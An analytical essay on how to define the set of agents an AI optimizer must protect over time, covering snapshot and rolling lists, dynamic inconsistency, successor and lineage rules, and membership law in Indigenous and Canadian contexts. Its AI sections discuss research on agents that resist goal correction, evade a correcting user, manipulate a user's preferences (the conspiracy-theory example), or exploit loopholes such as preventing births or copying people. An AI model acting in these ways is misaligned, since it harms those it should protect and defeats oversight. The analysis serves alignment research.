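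Including everyone can also be dangerous if the extrapolated people bargain over the outcome. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection by Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that if bargaining fails, the AI picks one person at random to rule. Suppose also that 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and that this suffering would be 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1, the lottery's expected value to everyone else is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01. They would therefore concede almost the whole future to the 1% to avoid the lottery. Yudkowsky concludes that bargaining must not start from such a lottery. This changes how much power members have, but not who is a member.

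One reader of Arbital doubts that "everyone alive" is the obvious group to include. A rich person might want influence to be allocated according to current power, and a parent of many children might want future generations to count. The reader argues that if the aim is to avoid a fight, the natural rule is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to start one. Equal shares would take much influence away from researchers, investors and regulators, who are best placed to object. Allocating influence to prevent fights might well keep the peace, but it would give the least to people who could not fight anyway and nothing to those not yet born.

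"Currently existing" also needs a cutoff date. A government that expected the wishes of each person alive on that date to count equally would have a reason to raise its birth rate beforehand.

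## Does a goal that refers to "now" stay stable over time?

An AI system that must serve humans "as they exist today" could list those humans once, when it is first switched on, or again every morning. If it updates the list daily, births add people and deaths remove them. A plan it rated best on Monday may then look wrong on Tuesday, even though everything happened as it expected.

### Three rules that sound alike

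Suppose Ann is alive today and Dee will be born tonight. An instruction to look after "those who exist" could mean any of these:

- A snapshot specification issued today covers only Ann.
- A tracking specification will cover Dee as soon as she is born, so today's plan for next week must already take account of her.
- A rolling snapshot covers "those who exist now", and the optimizer reads "now" afresh at each decision and applies the resulting list to the whole future. Today it plans the next century for Ann alone. Tomorrow it will plan the rest of the century for Ann and Dee.

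Snapshot and tracking each give the optimizer one fixed standard for judging a whole history. A rolling snapshot gives it a new standard whenever the population changes. A presentist who chooses repeatedly ends up with a rolling snapshot, and a drafter could easily write one by accident, because "protect everyone who now exists" is a natural instruction to give a program that reads its instructions at the start of every task.

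Tomorrow the optimizer will have hours of medical care to hand out. It can give Ann 10 and Dee none, or give each of them 6. Suppose for the moment that its rule is a goal of maximizing the total hours for the agents on its list. Using amounts makes the conflict easy to measure.

| Rule | Better choice, judged today | Better choice, judged tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot issued today | All to Ann (10 against 6) | All to Ann (10 against 6) |
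| Tracking | Share (12 against 10) | Share (12 against 10) |
| Rolling snapshot | All to Ann (10 against 6) | Share (12 against 10) |

The rolling optimizer reverses its choice overnight, although it knew from the start that Dee would arrive. This happens whenever newcomers gain more from sharing than the people already on the list lose. Here Ann loses 4 and Dee gains 6. If Dee gained only 3, giving everything to Ann would be best under both lists, so the optimizer would not reverse its choice.

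A rolling boundary constraint reverses itself in the same way. Today it permits the optimizer to set a timer that will seize Dee's plot, because she is not on today's list, but tomorrow it forbids the optimizer to seize the plot directly. If the plot is worth 10, arranging the seizure before midnight is worth up to 10.

### Monday's plan and Tuesday's choice

Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a person who has a fixed stock to consume over some period and picks the plan that looks best at the start. Strotz pointed out that we know only that he will start to follow the plan. When he reconsiders later, he may prefer a different one, even if he has learned nothing new.

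A person's best plan can change over time because of how he weighs the future. Strotz's example is drinking champagne on 26 September. If the date matters because it is his birthday, its weight stays the same as it approaches. If its weight depends on how soon it is, that weight changes, and the best plan may change too. Similarly, "the agents alive on 1 January 2030" refers to the same agents whenever someone uses the phrase, but who counts as "the agents alive now" depends on when someone asks.

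Strotz proved that a person who weighs dates by their distance will generally keep to his plans only if he discounts at a constant rate. In symbols, the weight of a satisfaction t years away must be

λ(t) = k^t

for some constant k. With k = 0.9, next year counts for 0.9 and the year after for 0.81. A year later those same two years count for 1 and 0.9. The ratio between them hasn't moved, so neither has the best way to divide money between them. Someone whose weights run 1, 0.6, 0.5 is in a different position. He values the second year at 83% of the first while both are ahead of him, but at only 60% once the first arrives, so he spends money that he had meant to save.

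In a rolling snapshot, Dee's weight relative to Ann's jumps from 0 to 1 on the night Dee is born, and no discount rate can make that change gradual.

Strotz also sketched a case in which the group changes. The oldest of several brothers divides the yearly income of an estate, and each brother cares about the others to some extent. One brother dies each year, the oldest first, so whoever is in charge knows that his successor will weigh the brothers' interests differently when dividing the money. He can put the estate in an irrevocable trust, or he can be especially generous to his favourites while he is in charge.

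These are examples of Strotz's two general strategies, precommitment and consistent planning. Both are open to the rolling optimizer.

If today's optimizer can precommit, it binds its successor. It expects Ann to get 6 and wants her to get 10, so it would pay up to 4 for a lock that prevents sharing. Tomorrow's optimizer would pay up to 2 to open the lock. A trader could therefore sell the lock to today's optimizer for 3 and the key to tomorrow's for 1. If both fees come out of Ann's share, she ends up with 2 and Dee with 6. Without the trades, each would have had 6, so the result is worse by today's list (2 instead of 6) and by tomorrow's (8 instead of 12).

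A Dutch book is a series of trades that each look worthwhile but together guarantee a loss. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* lists it among the problems that changing tastes can cause, and finds it milder where people settle on plans they don't later revise. This particular swindle works only on an optimizer with partial foresight. An optimizer that didn't foresee its change of mind would see no need for a lock, and one that foresaw everything wouldn't buy a lock that its successor could undo.

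People pay to bind themselves. Strotz mentions savers who joined Christmas clubs despite the low returns, and he took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, which meant giving up interest he could have used. He thought people would bind themselves more often if the future were less uncertain, since uncertainty makes them willing to pay to keep their options open.

A lock that works would make the optimizer consistent, but only by turning the rolling snapshot into an ordinary snapshot, dated from whenever the optimizer first found a lock. The drafter would have done better to choose the date. Preventing Dee's birth is also a kind of lock. Without her, tomorrow's list contains only Ann, who gets all 10, so prevention is worth up to 4 to today's optimizer. A tracking optimizer with the same goal has no such reason, because prevention would lower its total from 12 to 10. (If it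 maximized the average instead, prevention would raise its score from 6 to 10.)

Under consistent planning, today's optimizer treats its successor's behaviour as given and chooses the best action it can. Suppose it can't buy a lock or prevent the birth, but can use up the whole supply of care today in a wasteful way that gives Ann 7. Today's list ranks 7 above 6, so the optimizer uses up the care, including the 12 hours that Ann and Dee could have shared tomorrow. Planning ahead makes the optimizer's behaviour predictable, but it doesn't help Dee.

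Strotz suggested trusting a person's plans for dates that are not close, such as a savings plan that starts a couple of years from now. He was concerned with the temptation to favour the immediate future, which is weaker when a plan starts later. A delay doesn't help with a list, because a plan that the optimizer bases on the people alive today, but starts in two years, still leaves out everyone born in between.

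### Rewriting the line that reads "now"

Would a program that can edit itself replace the word "now" in its instructions with Ann's name? This simple edit would keep its goal tied to her over time.

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that nearly all goal-seeking systems will try to preserve their present goals, because a system is more likely to achieve a goal it continues to pursue. In an example from *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists an engineer who wants it to play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. Exceptions are rare, but a system that had become very poor might accept money to adopt a marketer's goals.

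Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. They imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command instead of a move, it can replace its own goal with one that gives every situation the highest possible score. What it does depends on how its designers built it:

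- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment. It types the command, because everything afterwards will count as perfect.
- An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present goal but doesn't predict that changing its goal will change its later moves. It is indifferent to the command and might type it by accident.
- A "realistic" agent also judges by its present goal, and it predicts correctly how its altered self would play. It would win fewer games, so it leaves its goal alone.

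Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy will modify itself only in ways that do no harm by its original goal, at least along the course of events that actually occurs. The proof assumes that neither the agent's goal nor its beliefs about the world depend on the modifications. An earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered agents that modify themselves only for a strict improvement, and Everitt and colleagues' theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

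The 2016 paper acknowledges a drawback of this kind of stability, which is that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a mistaken goal. If it is supposed to revise its goal as it learns, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. The rolling snapshot has a similar problem, except that its list changes with births rather than with learning. Once a realistic optimizer with this goal gains access to its own code, it has reason to freeze the current list. A snapshot or tracking optimizer doesn't have this reason, because its standard stays the same over time, but it would still resist a drafter who tried to replace that standard.

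### Planning as if nothing will change

An optimizer can also fail to resist a change because it leaves that change out of its planning. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function at first rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the reward function.

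At each step the agent judges the future by the reward function it has at that step, so its behaviour may be inconsistent. It might push rocks into the goal area and later take them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two designs:

- An agent that *considers* the inconsistency predicts that its later self will pursue whatever goal it then has. It keeps away from the user and goes on collecting rocks.
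- An agent that *ignores* the inconsistency plans as if its present self would choose all its future actions. It has no reason to avoid the user, so the correction happens and it collects diamonds.

Whether an agent should consider changes to its goal or ignore them depends on whether the designer is more worried about accidents that corrupt the goal or about being unable to change it. The training method may influence which kind of agent results. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA, a standard way of learning from reward, may naturally produce agents that consider such changes, while Q-learning, another standard method, may produce agents that ignore them.

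Dee is better off with an ignoring optimizer. It expects to give everything to Ann tomorrow, so it doesn't pay for a lock. When tomorrow comes, Dee is on its list, and it shares with her. It also doesn't pay for a timer on her plot, because it expects to be free to seize the plot itself.

But an ignoring optimizer still decides by today's list. If dumping waste in a river saves money this year and will poison only people who are not yet born, it dumps the waste. The guarantee also depends on Everitt and colleagues' assumption that the reward function is private to the agent, meaning that a change in it has no direct effect on the outside world. That assumption fails here, because the birth that adds Dee to the list also puts her in a house and in the queue for medical care. The optimizer wouldn't prevent her birth to keep its list short, but it might do so to keep the house for Ann.

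### When wishes change instead of populations

The most detailed comparison of fixed and moving standards concerns what people want rather than who exists. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues start from a Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent that acts step by step, with states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a reward function. They add a set of "cognitive states" θ, each with its own reward function R_θ, and let the agent's actions change θ as well as the world. The same event can then score well under one θ and badly under another. If no policy is best under every θ that could arise, someone has to decide which θ to use when judging policies.

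In their main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories that would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently never wants to see them, but he would always want to once converted.

Suppose the system scores each step by Bob's wishes at that step. The first exposure scores -100 and each later one scores +100, so converting him gives a positive total in any plan of three steps or more. If the system scores every step by his initial wishes, it leaves him alone. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it works to keep him one even when he begins to change his mind. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same. Regularly updating a list of agents has a similar flaw, since an optimizer can prevent births before each update.

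Judging by initial wishes can even work against the person who had them. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, at a loss of 10 per step by his new standard.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The last column of the table, added for this report, gives the nearest equivalent for a protected set.

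| Objective | Whose wishes count | Main weakness | Equivalent for who exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards changing them | Tracking |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections | Whoever is alive at the end |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Locks them in | Snapshot |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Can still reward harmful influence, as with Derek | Whoever would have existed without the optimizer |
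| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the system | Often allows only inaction | Tracking, with no influence on who exists |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Weaker systems, and some influence works in one step | Whoever exists now, looking one step ahead |
| Privileged | Those the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which those are | A list that the designer considers correct |
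| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction | Everyone who could come to exist |

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every θ that could arise. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved under one θ without becoming worse under another.

The rolling snapshot has an equivalent too, in an appendix. It is the initial objective with replanning. At each time t, the system chooses the action that maximizes

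R_θt summed over the next H steps

where θt is the person's cognitive state at t. As Carroll and colleagues note, this is essentially the agent that ignores changes in its own reward function. With Derek, it talks him into becoming a poet and stops encouraging him once he dislikes it. It takes account of the man he has become, but only after making him that man.

### Long horizons

Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem about the real-time objective, the counterpart of tracking. It covers finite, deterministic problems with exactly two reward functions, where a single action, available in some state the agent can reach, permanently switches from one to the other. If the agent can earn a higher long-run average reward after the switch than without it, and the planning horizon is long enough, then every optimal policy makes the switch.

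If switching raises the agent's reward per step, a long enough plan makes up for any fixed penalty for switching. For example, if the agent gets 6 per step before the switch and 7 afterwards, and the penalty is 50, switching gives a higher total reward in any plan longer than 50 steps.

The proof doesn't depend on what θ stands for, so θ could also be the list of living agents. An optimizer whose goal is to benefit whoever exists will then, given enough time, change the population if another would score higher on average. Death satisfies the theorem's requirement that the switch be permanent. But real populations have far more than two possible memberships, and chance affects all of them, so the theorem gives no exact result for them.

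It also concerns a goal, while a boundary constraint has no score to raise. But the optimizer under a tracking constraint does have a score, and the same arithmetic applies to it. If an empty plot adds 0.05 a year to that score and preventing a birth subtracts 1, prevention produces a net gain after twenty years. This is a point in favour of Davidad's short-lived rules. But short horizons don't remove every such incentive. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises engagement at once and erodes users' trust in the site only later, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it. Blocking the launch of a software agent could likewise raise the optimizer's score immediately.

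The analogy is weakest for ParetoUD. Bob exists before and after his conversion, so he could object at either time. If Dee's birth can be prevented, applying the test to her means asking whether she would prefer a plan in which she is born to one in which she isn't, and philosophers disagree about whether that comparison makes sense.

### One standard for every date

The remaining reply is to give the optimizer a fixed standard and let the facts about who exists change. Everitt and colleagues describe a version for goals, in which the agent treats the intended goal as fixed but partly unknown, and treats what its user tells it as evidence about that goal. This agent goes to a trustworthy user as soon as it can, because a correction helps it do what it is already trying to do. However, it may be so eager for evidence that it interrogates the user by force. The designer must also specify in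 advance how the user's behaviour relates to the intended goal, because the agent never observes that goal and so can't learn the relation from data.

Births are easier to handle because the optimizer doesn't need to discover any hidden goal. It already has the information that Dee will be born, so the drafter only has to make today's plan comply with tomorrow's list. The rolling optimizer gets a new snapshot rule each morning. The cumulative specification also holds today's plan to the rule of every later morning, so it forbids both the timer and the poisoned river. Tracking also forbids any breach that happens while its victim exists.

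Consistency also has a drawback. The system that converts Bob under the real-time objective is consistent, so no later version of it will try to undo what it did, whereas a rolling optimizer's successor may undo some of the damage. If a drafter makes a mistake in a timeless rule, nothing inside the optimizer will work against that mistake, and a realistic optimizer will act to preserve it.

A drafter could deal with this by combining two of the remedies. The rule would be timeless, so that births never change the standard, and the optimizer would ignore the possibility that people might amend the rule. Ignoring a possible change works better for amendments than for births, because an edit to a program's instructions has far fewer other effects than a new person, who needs things like housing. The optimizer would then have no reason to stop people from correcting it, although anything irreversible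 it did before the correction would remain.

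## Can protection pass from the original agents to their successors?

A timeless rule can start from a list and still protect agents who don't exist yet. For example, a drafter could protect "Ann, Ben, Cal and their successors". A lineage rule like this passes protection from the listed agents to their descendants, copies or other continuers. New Caledonia's clause for the children of qualified voters works this way. Which agents such a rule protects depends almost entirely on what counts as a successor.

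### Building the family step by step

Let L be the agents who exist on the date of issue, and let xSy mean that y is an immediate successor of x. The covered family grows in rounds:

- C₀ = L
- Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ together with every y such that xSy for some x in Cₙ

The rule covers an agent if it appears in any round, meaning that some chain of successors, however long, leads from Ann, Ben or Cal to that agent. The rule is a snapshot specification if nothing counts as a successor, and the cumulative specification if every newcomer counts as a successor of somebody already covered.

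Gadducci and colleagues also link distant states by chaining single steps, and they point out that a direct step between two states may give a different result from a route through a third. An engineer could move Ann straight to a new machine, or could store her as a file for a year and then start a program from it. If only agents can be links in the chain, the chain breaks at the file, so the drafter has to allow links that aren't agents.

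This definition adds successors without dropping anyone. Protection that comes with an office works differently, since Ruiz loses her guards when Shah takes over. If protection passed to successors that way, an optimizer could persuade Ann to give hers to a compliant program and then attack her.

There are at least four candidates for S, and the results for Ann's two copies, Bel (the agent formed when Ben and Cal merged), and Dee depend on which one is used.

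| Successor relation | Ann-1 and Ann-2 | Bel | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent | Ann-2 only if copying counts as having a child | only if merging counts as having a child | yes, if she has a covered parent |
| Copying | both | only if a merger counts as a copy | no |
| Psychological continuity | both | yes, if she keeps enough of Ben or Cal | no |
| Appointment | Ann-2 only if Ann names her | only if someone covered names her | only if someone covered names her |

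Appointment is the easiest form of succession to check, because it leaves a record and requires no theory of persons. The AI-run A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose would pass authority from one AI to another by appointment. But an agent can appoint anything as its successor. A company that wants its software protected could pay Ann to appoint the software, much as a trust beneficiary can add an heir by adopting an adult.

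A limit on appointments helps only if it is very strict. If each covered agent may name one successor, then after ten rounds there are 11 covered agents for each original one, including the original. If each may name two, there are 2,047. Copying is unlimited unless the drafter adds a limit.

### Nozick's closest continuer

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a stricter relation in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). On his closest-continuer theory, a later person is Ann only if that person developed from her, resembles her closely enough, and continues her more closely than anyone else at the time. At most one person can meet these conditions, so if two candidates tie, neither is Ann. In *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, Slors (2004) writes that on this theory human beings can split but persons cannot.

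If protection followed this relation, an optimizer could attack Ann by copying her. It could run two exact copies of her on identical new machines. Since neither copy would have a better claim to be Ann, neither would count as her, and the optimizer could then breach both. A constraint that forbids only intrusion wouldn't stop it from making the copies.

The tie also makes protection depend on events elsewhere. If one of the copies fails to start, the other has no rival and is Ann. Someone checking whether Ann-2 is protected would have to find out whether the other copy started, on a machine Ann-2 has never used.

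A drafter could break ties by giving extra weight to the old machine, or to whichever copy started first. Nozick's theory permits this because, as he says in a passage reproduced in *closest continuer, closest predecessor and the quandary of overlap situations* (2010), it doesn't determine which dimensions of closeness count or how to weigh them. Whoever chooses the weights therefore chooses which successor inherits the protection. Bel's case raises a similar question, since she may be the closest continuer of both Ben and Cal but can't be identical to two different people.

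### Parfit and Lewis on the same split

Derek Parfit thought that which copy is Ann matters much less than it seems to. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, he argues that in a case of division there seem to be three people, the original and the two who result. Neither of the two is the original, but her relation to each contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, so she has no reason to fear division as she would fear death. If protection followed what matters in survival, it would pass to both copies.

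He calls this relation R and divides it into two parts. Connectedness is the number and strength of direct links, such as a memory of an experience or an intention later carried out. Continuity is an overlapping chain of such links, each strong enough. Suppose Ann keeps 90% of her direct links from one year to the next, and a strong link requires half of them. Continuity then holds as long as she lives. But her direct connection to the Ann on the list falls below half after seven years (0.9⁷ ≈ 48%) and is about 12% after twenty.

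A drafter who wants to protect Ann into old age should therefore use continuity. It would be perverse to let others intrude on an old woman because she has changed since her youth, even if, as Parfit thought, it could be rational to care less about one's own distant future because the connection weakens. But continuity also protects every later copy in a chain of copies, however little it has in common with the original.

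David Lewis wanted to keep the ordinary view that identity is what matters. On his account, there were two people before the split, and they shared their early life as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Parfit objected that the long future can still go to the wrong person. If Ann-1 dies soon after the copying and Ann-2 lives for decades, that future belongs to Ann-2, a different person who once shared Ann-1's life.

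Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied that before the split the two people share every thought, so neither can have a wish about only herself. The wish must be plural, and it could be either of these:

- weak: let at least one of us survive;
- strong: let all of us survive.

He argued that the weak wish is the one that matters. Ann-2 clearly gets what she wanted, although the strong wish fails for her too when Ann-1 dies. He illustrated this with an insurance policy under which a company regularly records your mind and, if you die in an accident, plays the latest recording into a new body. Anyone satisfied with that policy mostly has the weak wish.

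The weak wish corresponds to the some-counterpart reading of a snapshot, and the strong wish to the every-counterpart reading. The weak wish would make a poor rule because it would let an optimizer kill Ann-1 whenever a copy is running elsewhere. Lewis's argument also depends on Ann-1 and Ann-2 sharing their thoughts, which they stop doing at the split. From then on, Ann-1 can want her own survival, and she has as much reason to want it as Ann-2 has to want hers.

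| View | Ann-1 and Ann-2, if they tie | Bel | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | neither | at most one of Ben and Cal | not covered |
| Parfit | both, as successors | covered, if enough of either continues in her | not covered |
| Lewis | both, as people who were on the list from the start | covered, as both Ben and Cal | not covered |

On Lewis's view, a plain snapshot already covers both copies, so it needs no lineage rule. But nobody can tell on the date of issue how many people the name "Ann" stands for, because that depends on how often someone copies her later.

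None of the three views helps Dee. A child doesn't continue her parent's mind, so only descent or appointment could bring her in.

### One parent, two parents, or something between

American tribes have used descent to decide membership for long enough to show how such a rule works over time. A tribe typically starts from a base roll, a list of its members at some past date. The Cherokee Nation admits anyone with a direct ancestor, however distant, on the Dawes Rolls, which federal officials compiled around 1900. The Navajo Nation also requires a "blood quantum" of at least one quarter, meaning that at least a quarter of a person's ancestry must be Navajo.

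A membership rule with no minimum blood quantum can keep a community from dying out, while a minimum keeps membership, and any shared income or land, among people with closer family ties. Critics of blood quantum object that it treats belonging as a fraction that can only shrink when members marry outsiders, and that the federal government did much to spread it.

A simple model shows how much the results of such rules can differ. Suppose a tenth of a population is covered, people choose partners at random, and everyone has the same number of children. The table gives the covered share in each generation. The middle row follows Canada's rule, under which the second generation in a row with an outside parent loses status.

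| Rule | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One covered parent is enough | 10% | 19% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 97% |
| Canada's rule | 10% | 19% | 5% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| Both parents must be covered | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | ~0% | ~0% | ~0% |

In the first row, the *uncovered* share is squared each generation, so a rule that starts with a small group eventually covers nearly everyone. In the last row, the covered share is squared and shrinks toward zero. Coverage changes more slowly in real communities, because people often choose partners from their own community. An unrelated newcomer who has no children with anyone covered stays uncovered under all three rules, as does her whole family.

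Successors also inherit the base roll's mistakes. The Dawes officials listed people whom Cherokees had once enslaved, and their families, on a separate roll of "Freedmen" without recording any blood fraction, even when they had Cherokee ancestors. In 2007 Cherokee voters excluded most of the Freedmen's descendants by requiring an ancestor listed "by blood". A federal court restored the descendants' rights in 2017 under an 1866 treaty, and the Cherokee Nation's Supreme Court struck out the words "by blood" in 2021.

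### Canada's second-generation cut-off

Canada's Indian Act gives certain rights and services to people it registers as "status Indians". A person with two registered or entitled parents generally comes under section 6(1), and a person with one under section 6(2), according to Indigenous Services Canada's *Rights-Holders Information Kit*. Both groups get the same benefits but differ in their ability to pass status on to their children.

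Suppose Mary has 6(1) status and has a son, Joe, with a man who has no status. Joe gets 6(2) status. If he has a daughter with a woman without status, the daughter gets no status. If the mother also has 6(2) status, the daughter gets 6(1) status, as Mary had. Blood quantum never resets like this, because two parents who are each one half have a child who is one half. However, a grandchild with one full-blooded grandparent would meet a one-quarter minimum but have no status in Canada.

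In one of the kit's examples, a child born before 17 April 1985 has 6(1) status and can pass status on with any partner, while a sibling born later has 6(2) status and may not be able to.

Parliament introduced the cut-off in 1985, when it restored status to many women who had lost it by marrying men without status. First Nations had raised concerns about pressure on resources and the erosion of their cultures, and expected many new registrants to have no current ties to a community. Critics answer that discriminatory law had separated these people from their communities. In consultations in 2018–19, First Nations suggested remedies ranging from a one-parent rule to blood quantum, DNA tests and full control over their own membership, but reached no consensus.

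About 29% of registered people have 6(2) status. The kit warns that some communities may eventually have no registered members, yet the national projections don't show a fall by 2066. Indigenous Services Canada's *Demographic projections of the effect of the removal of the second-generation cut-off* gives these Statistics Canada figures:

| Scenario | Present rule, 2029 | Present rule, 2066 | One-parent rule, 2066 | Difference in 2066 |
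|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low growth | 1,146,700 | 1,220,600 | 1,525,100 | 304,500 |
| Medium growth | 1,164,800 | 1,315,200 | 1,702,300 | 387,100 |
| High growth | 1,245,300 | 1,626,600 | 2,065,000 | 438,400 |

The scenarios assume that a one-parent rule takes effect on 1 April 2028 and reaches back to 1985. They differ in fertility and in how many newly entitled people apply, which is hard to predict. The national total can keep rising while small communities shrink, especially since late registrations under an earlier reform are still adding people. The decline may not be visible by 2066, since, according to the kit, most First Nations are expected to feel the effect within four generations.

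The cut-off was still in force in November 2026. Bill S-2, which the government introduced in the Senate in May 2025, originally dealt with other inequities. Senators added a one-parent rule that would start a year after the bill became law. paNOW's *Opposition parties back changes to status rules in Indian Act* (2026) reports that all four opposition parties in the House of Commons supported ending the cut-off, while the governing Liberals wanted more consultation first. Murray's *ISC Minister Pushing to curb Second-Generation Cut-Off Legislation* (2026) reports that in July the responsible minister, Mandy Gull-Masty, promised to push for separate legislation by the end of the year.

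Supporters of the Senate's version say the consultation has gone on long enough. The senator who proposed the amendments claims the backing of some 500 First Nations (Passafiume, *Senator, MP, advocate call on Ottawa to pass Indian Act status law*, 2026). UBCIC, a body of British Columbia chiefs that supports the bill, says in *Carney Government Regresses on Women's Rights* (2026) that Liberal committee members blocked the bill's detailed review on 22 October. The bill was still before the committee on 2 November, according to the Anishinabek Nation (2026). Meanwhile, officials can refuse applicants affected by the cut-off, who would have to reapply if the law changed (Indigenous Services Canada, *Bill S-2, An Act to amend the Indian Act (new registration entitlements)*).

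Some people want to replace the whole system. Wab Kinew, the premier of Manitoba, who is First Nations, calls for working with First Nations governments to abolish the Indian Act, but others fear that abolishing it would weaken treaty rights, health benefits and tax exemptions, according to BTPM's *Canadian, Indigenous leaders meet to discuss reforming, abolishing divisive Indian Act* (2026).

Canada's ordinary citizenship law now uses a different kind of limit. According to Legit.ng's *Canada Scraps First-Generation Citizenship Limit, Recognizing Thousands Born Abroad as Citizens*, since December 2025 a Canadian parent born abroad can pass citizenship to a child born abroad if the parent spent at least 1,095 days in Canada before the birth. Citizenship can pass down indefinitely if each generation meets this requirement. A similar test for copies would slow mass production, but it would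 leave a genuine new agent unprotected if no already protected agent had spent enough time with it.

### Ancestry and the right to vote

American courts have twice considered lineage rules, which combine a date with a rule of descent. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed Hawaii's elections for the trustees of an agency that ran programmes for native people. Only descendants of people who lived in the islands in 1778, the year Captain Cook arrived, could vote. Harold Rice, a citizen of Hawaii without such an ancestor, sued.

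Hawaii argued that the restriction resembled the special treatment that federal law allows for Indian tribes, and that it only matched the voters to the beneficiaries. The Court ruled against the state, seven to two. It held that ancestry was a proxy for race here, that these were state elections rather than tribal ones, and that the Fifteenth Amendment forbids racial limits on voting. Justice Stevens, in dissent, stressed the government's obligations to a people whose kingdom the United States had helped overthrow.

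Justice Breyer agreed with the result because he thought that a state, which isn't itself a tribe, could not reasonably define membership so broadly. One ancestor in 1778 was enough to qualify, so after nine generations of mixing a voter might be less than one five-hundredth original Hawaiian (2⁹ = 512).

*Davis v. Guam* (2019) concerned a planned vote on Guam's future relationship with the United States. Guam limited the vote to people who had become citizens under a federal act of 1950 and their descendants. It argued that this group was political because it consisted of the people who had been colonized, and that they alone were entitled to decide what should follow. It also argued that the vote would only be advisory. A federal appeals court struck down the limit because it closely tracked earlier laws defining the Chamorro, the island's indigenous people. The court held that the Fifteenth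 Amendment, which bars racial restrictions on voting, applied even to an advisory vote because the vote would still decide a public question.

Both governments had a serious argument, since newcomers who arrived because of colonization can outvote the people it harmed. That argument supports giving a particular group a say over its own future, but it doesn't justify denying anyone else protection from intrusion, which Dee needs whoever her parents are. The courts objected that a person's rights should not depend on her ancestors. This objection is stronger against a boundary constraint than against these elections, because an unlisted family would lose far more than a vote.

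### A list that someone can extend

A drafter could instead keep a fixed list and authorize a body to add to it. The body could admit Dee without asking about her ancestors and reject a million copies that Ann made to gain an advantage. It could also examine hard cases, such as Bel, one at a time.

Delay is a serious weakness. If the body meets once a year and newcomers arrive at 2% a year, about 2% of agents are unprotected just before each meeting. If software agents double every year, half of them are unprotected at that point. An optimizer that would gain from breaching a newcomer's boundary has a reason to act before the meeting, or to keep the body busy with other matters. Canada's experience suggests that a legislature can take much longer than a year to admit people, even when most parties want to.

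Existing members may also refuse newcomers for reasons of their own. Santa Clara Pueblo, in New Mexico, admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not those of women who did. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear the women's challenge, which left the decision to the tribe. There is a good case for that outcome, because outsiders have often used control over tribal membership to weaken tribes. But it means people who are not on the list depend on current members to admit them.

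The lineage rule, the cumulative specification and the extendable list can each be captured, though by different people:

| Rule | Does it cover an unrelated newcomer? | Who could capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage rule | no, unless someone covered can appoint her | whoever makes successors, keeps the family records or defines succession |
| Cumulative specification | yes, as soon as she exists | whoever decides or detects what counts as an agent |
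| Extendable list | only once the body adds her | the body's members, and whoever supplies their evidence |

An optimizer could fill more than one of these roles. If it runs the computers, it may hold the only logs of who copied whom and also be the best available detector of agents. The cumulative specification depends least on such records when an agent enters, because the agent's origin doesn't matter. It still requires a way to track the agent afterwards, and an optimizer that controls the detector can leave the agent out from the start.

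Two changes would make an extendable list harder to exploit. The body could be allowed to add names but not remove them, so that capturing it would never expose anyone already listed. The rule could also protect newcomers provisionally until the body had considered them, which would remove the optimizer's reason to delay the meeting. With both changes, the rule would be close to the cumulative specification, but the body could still reject a newcomer.
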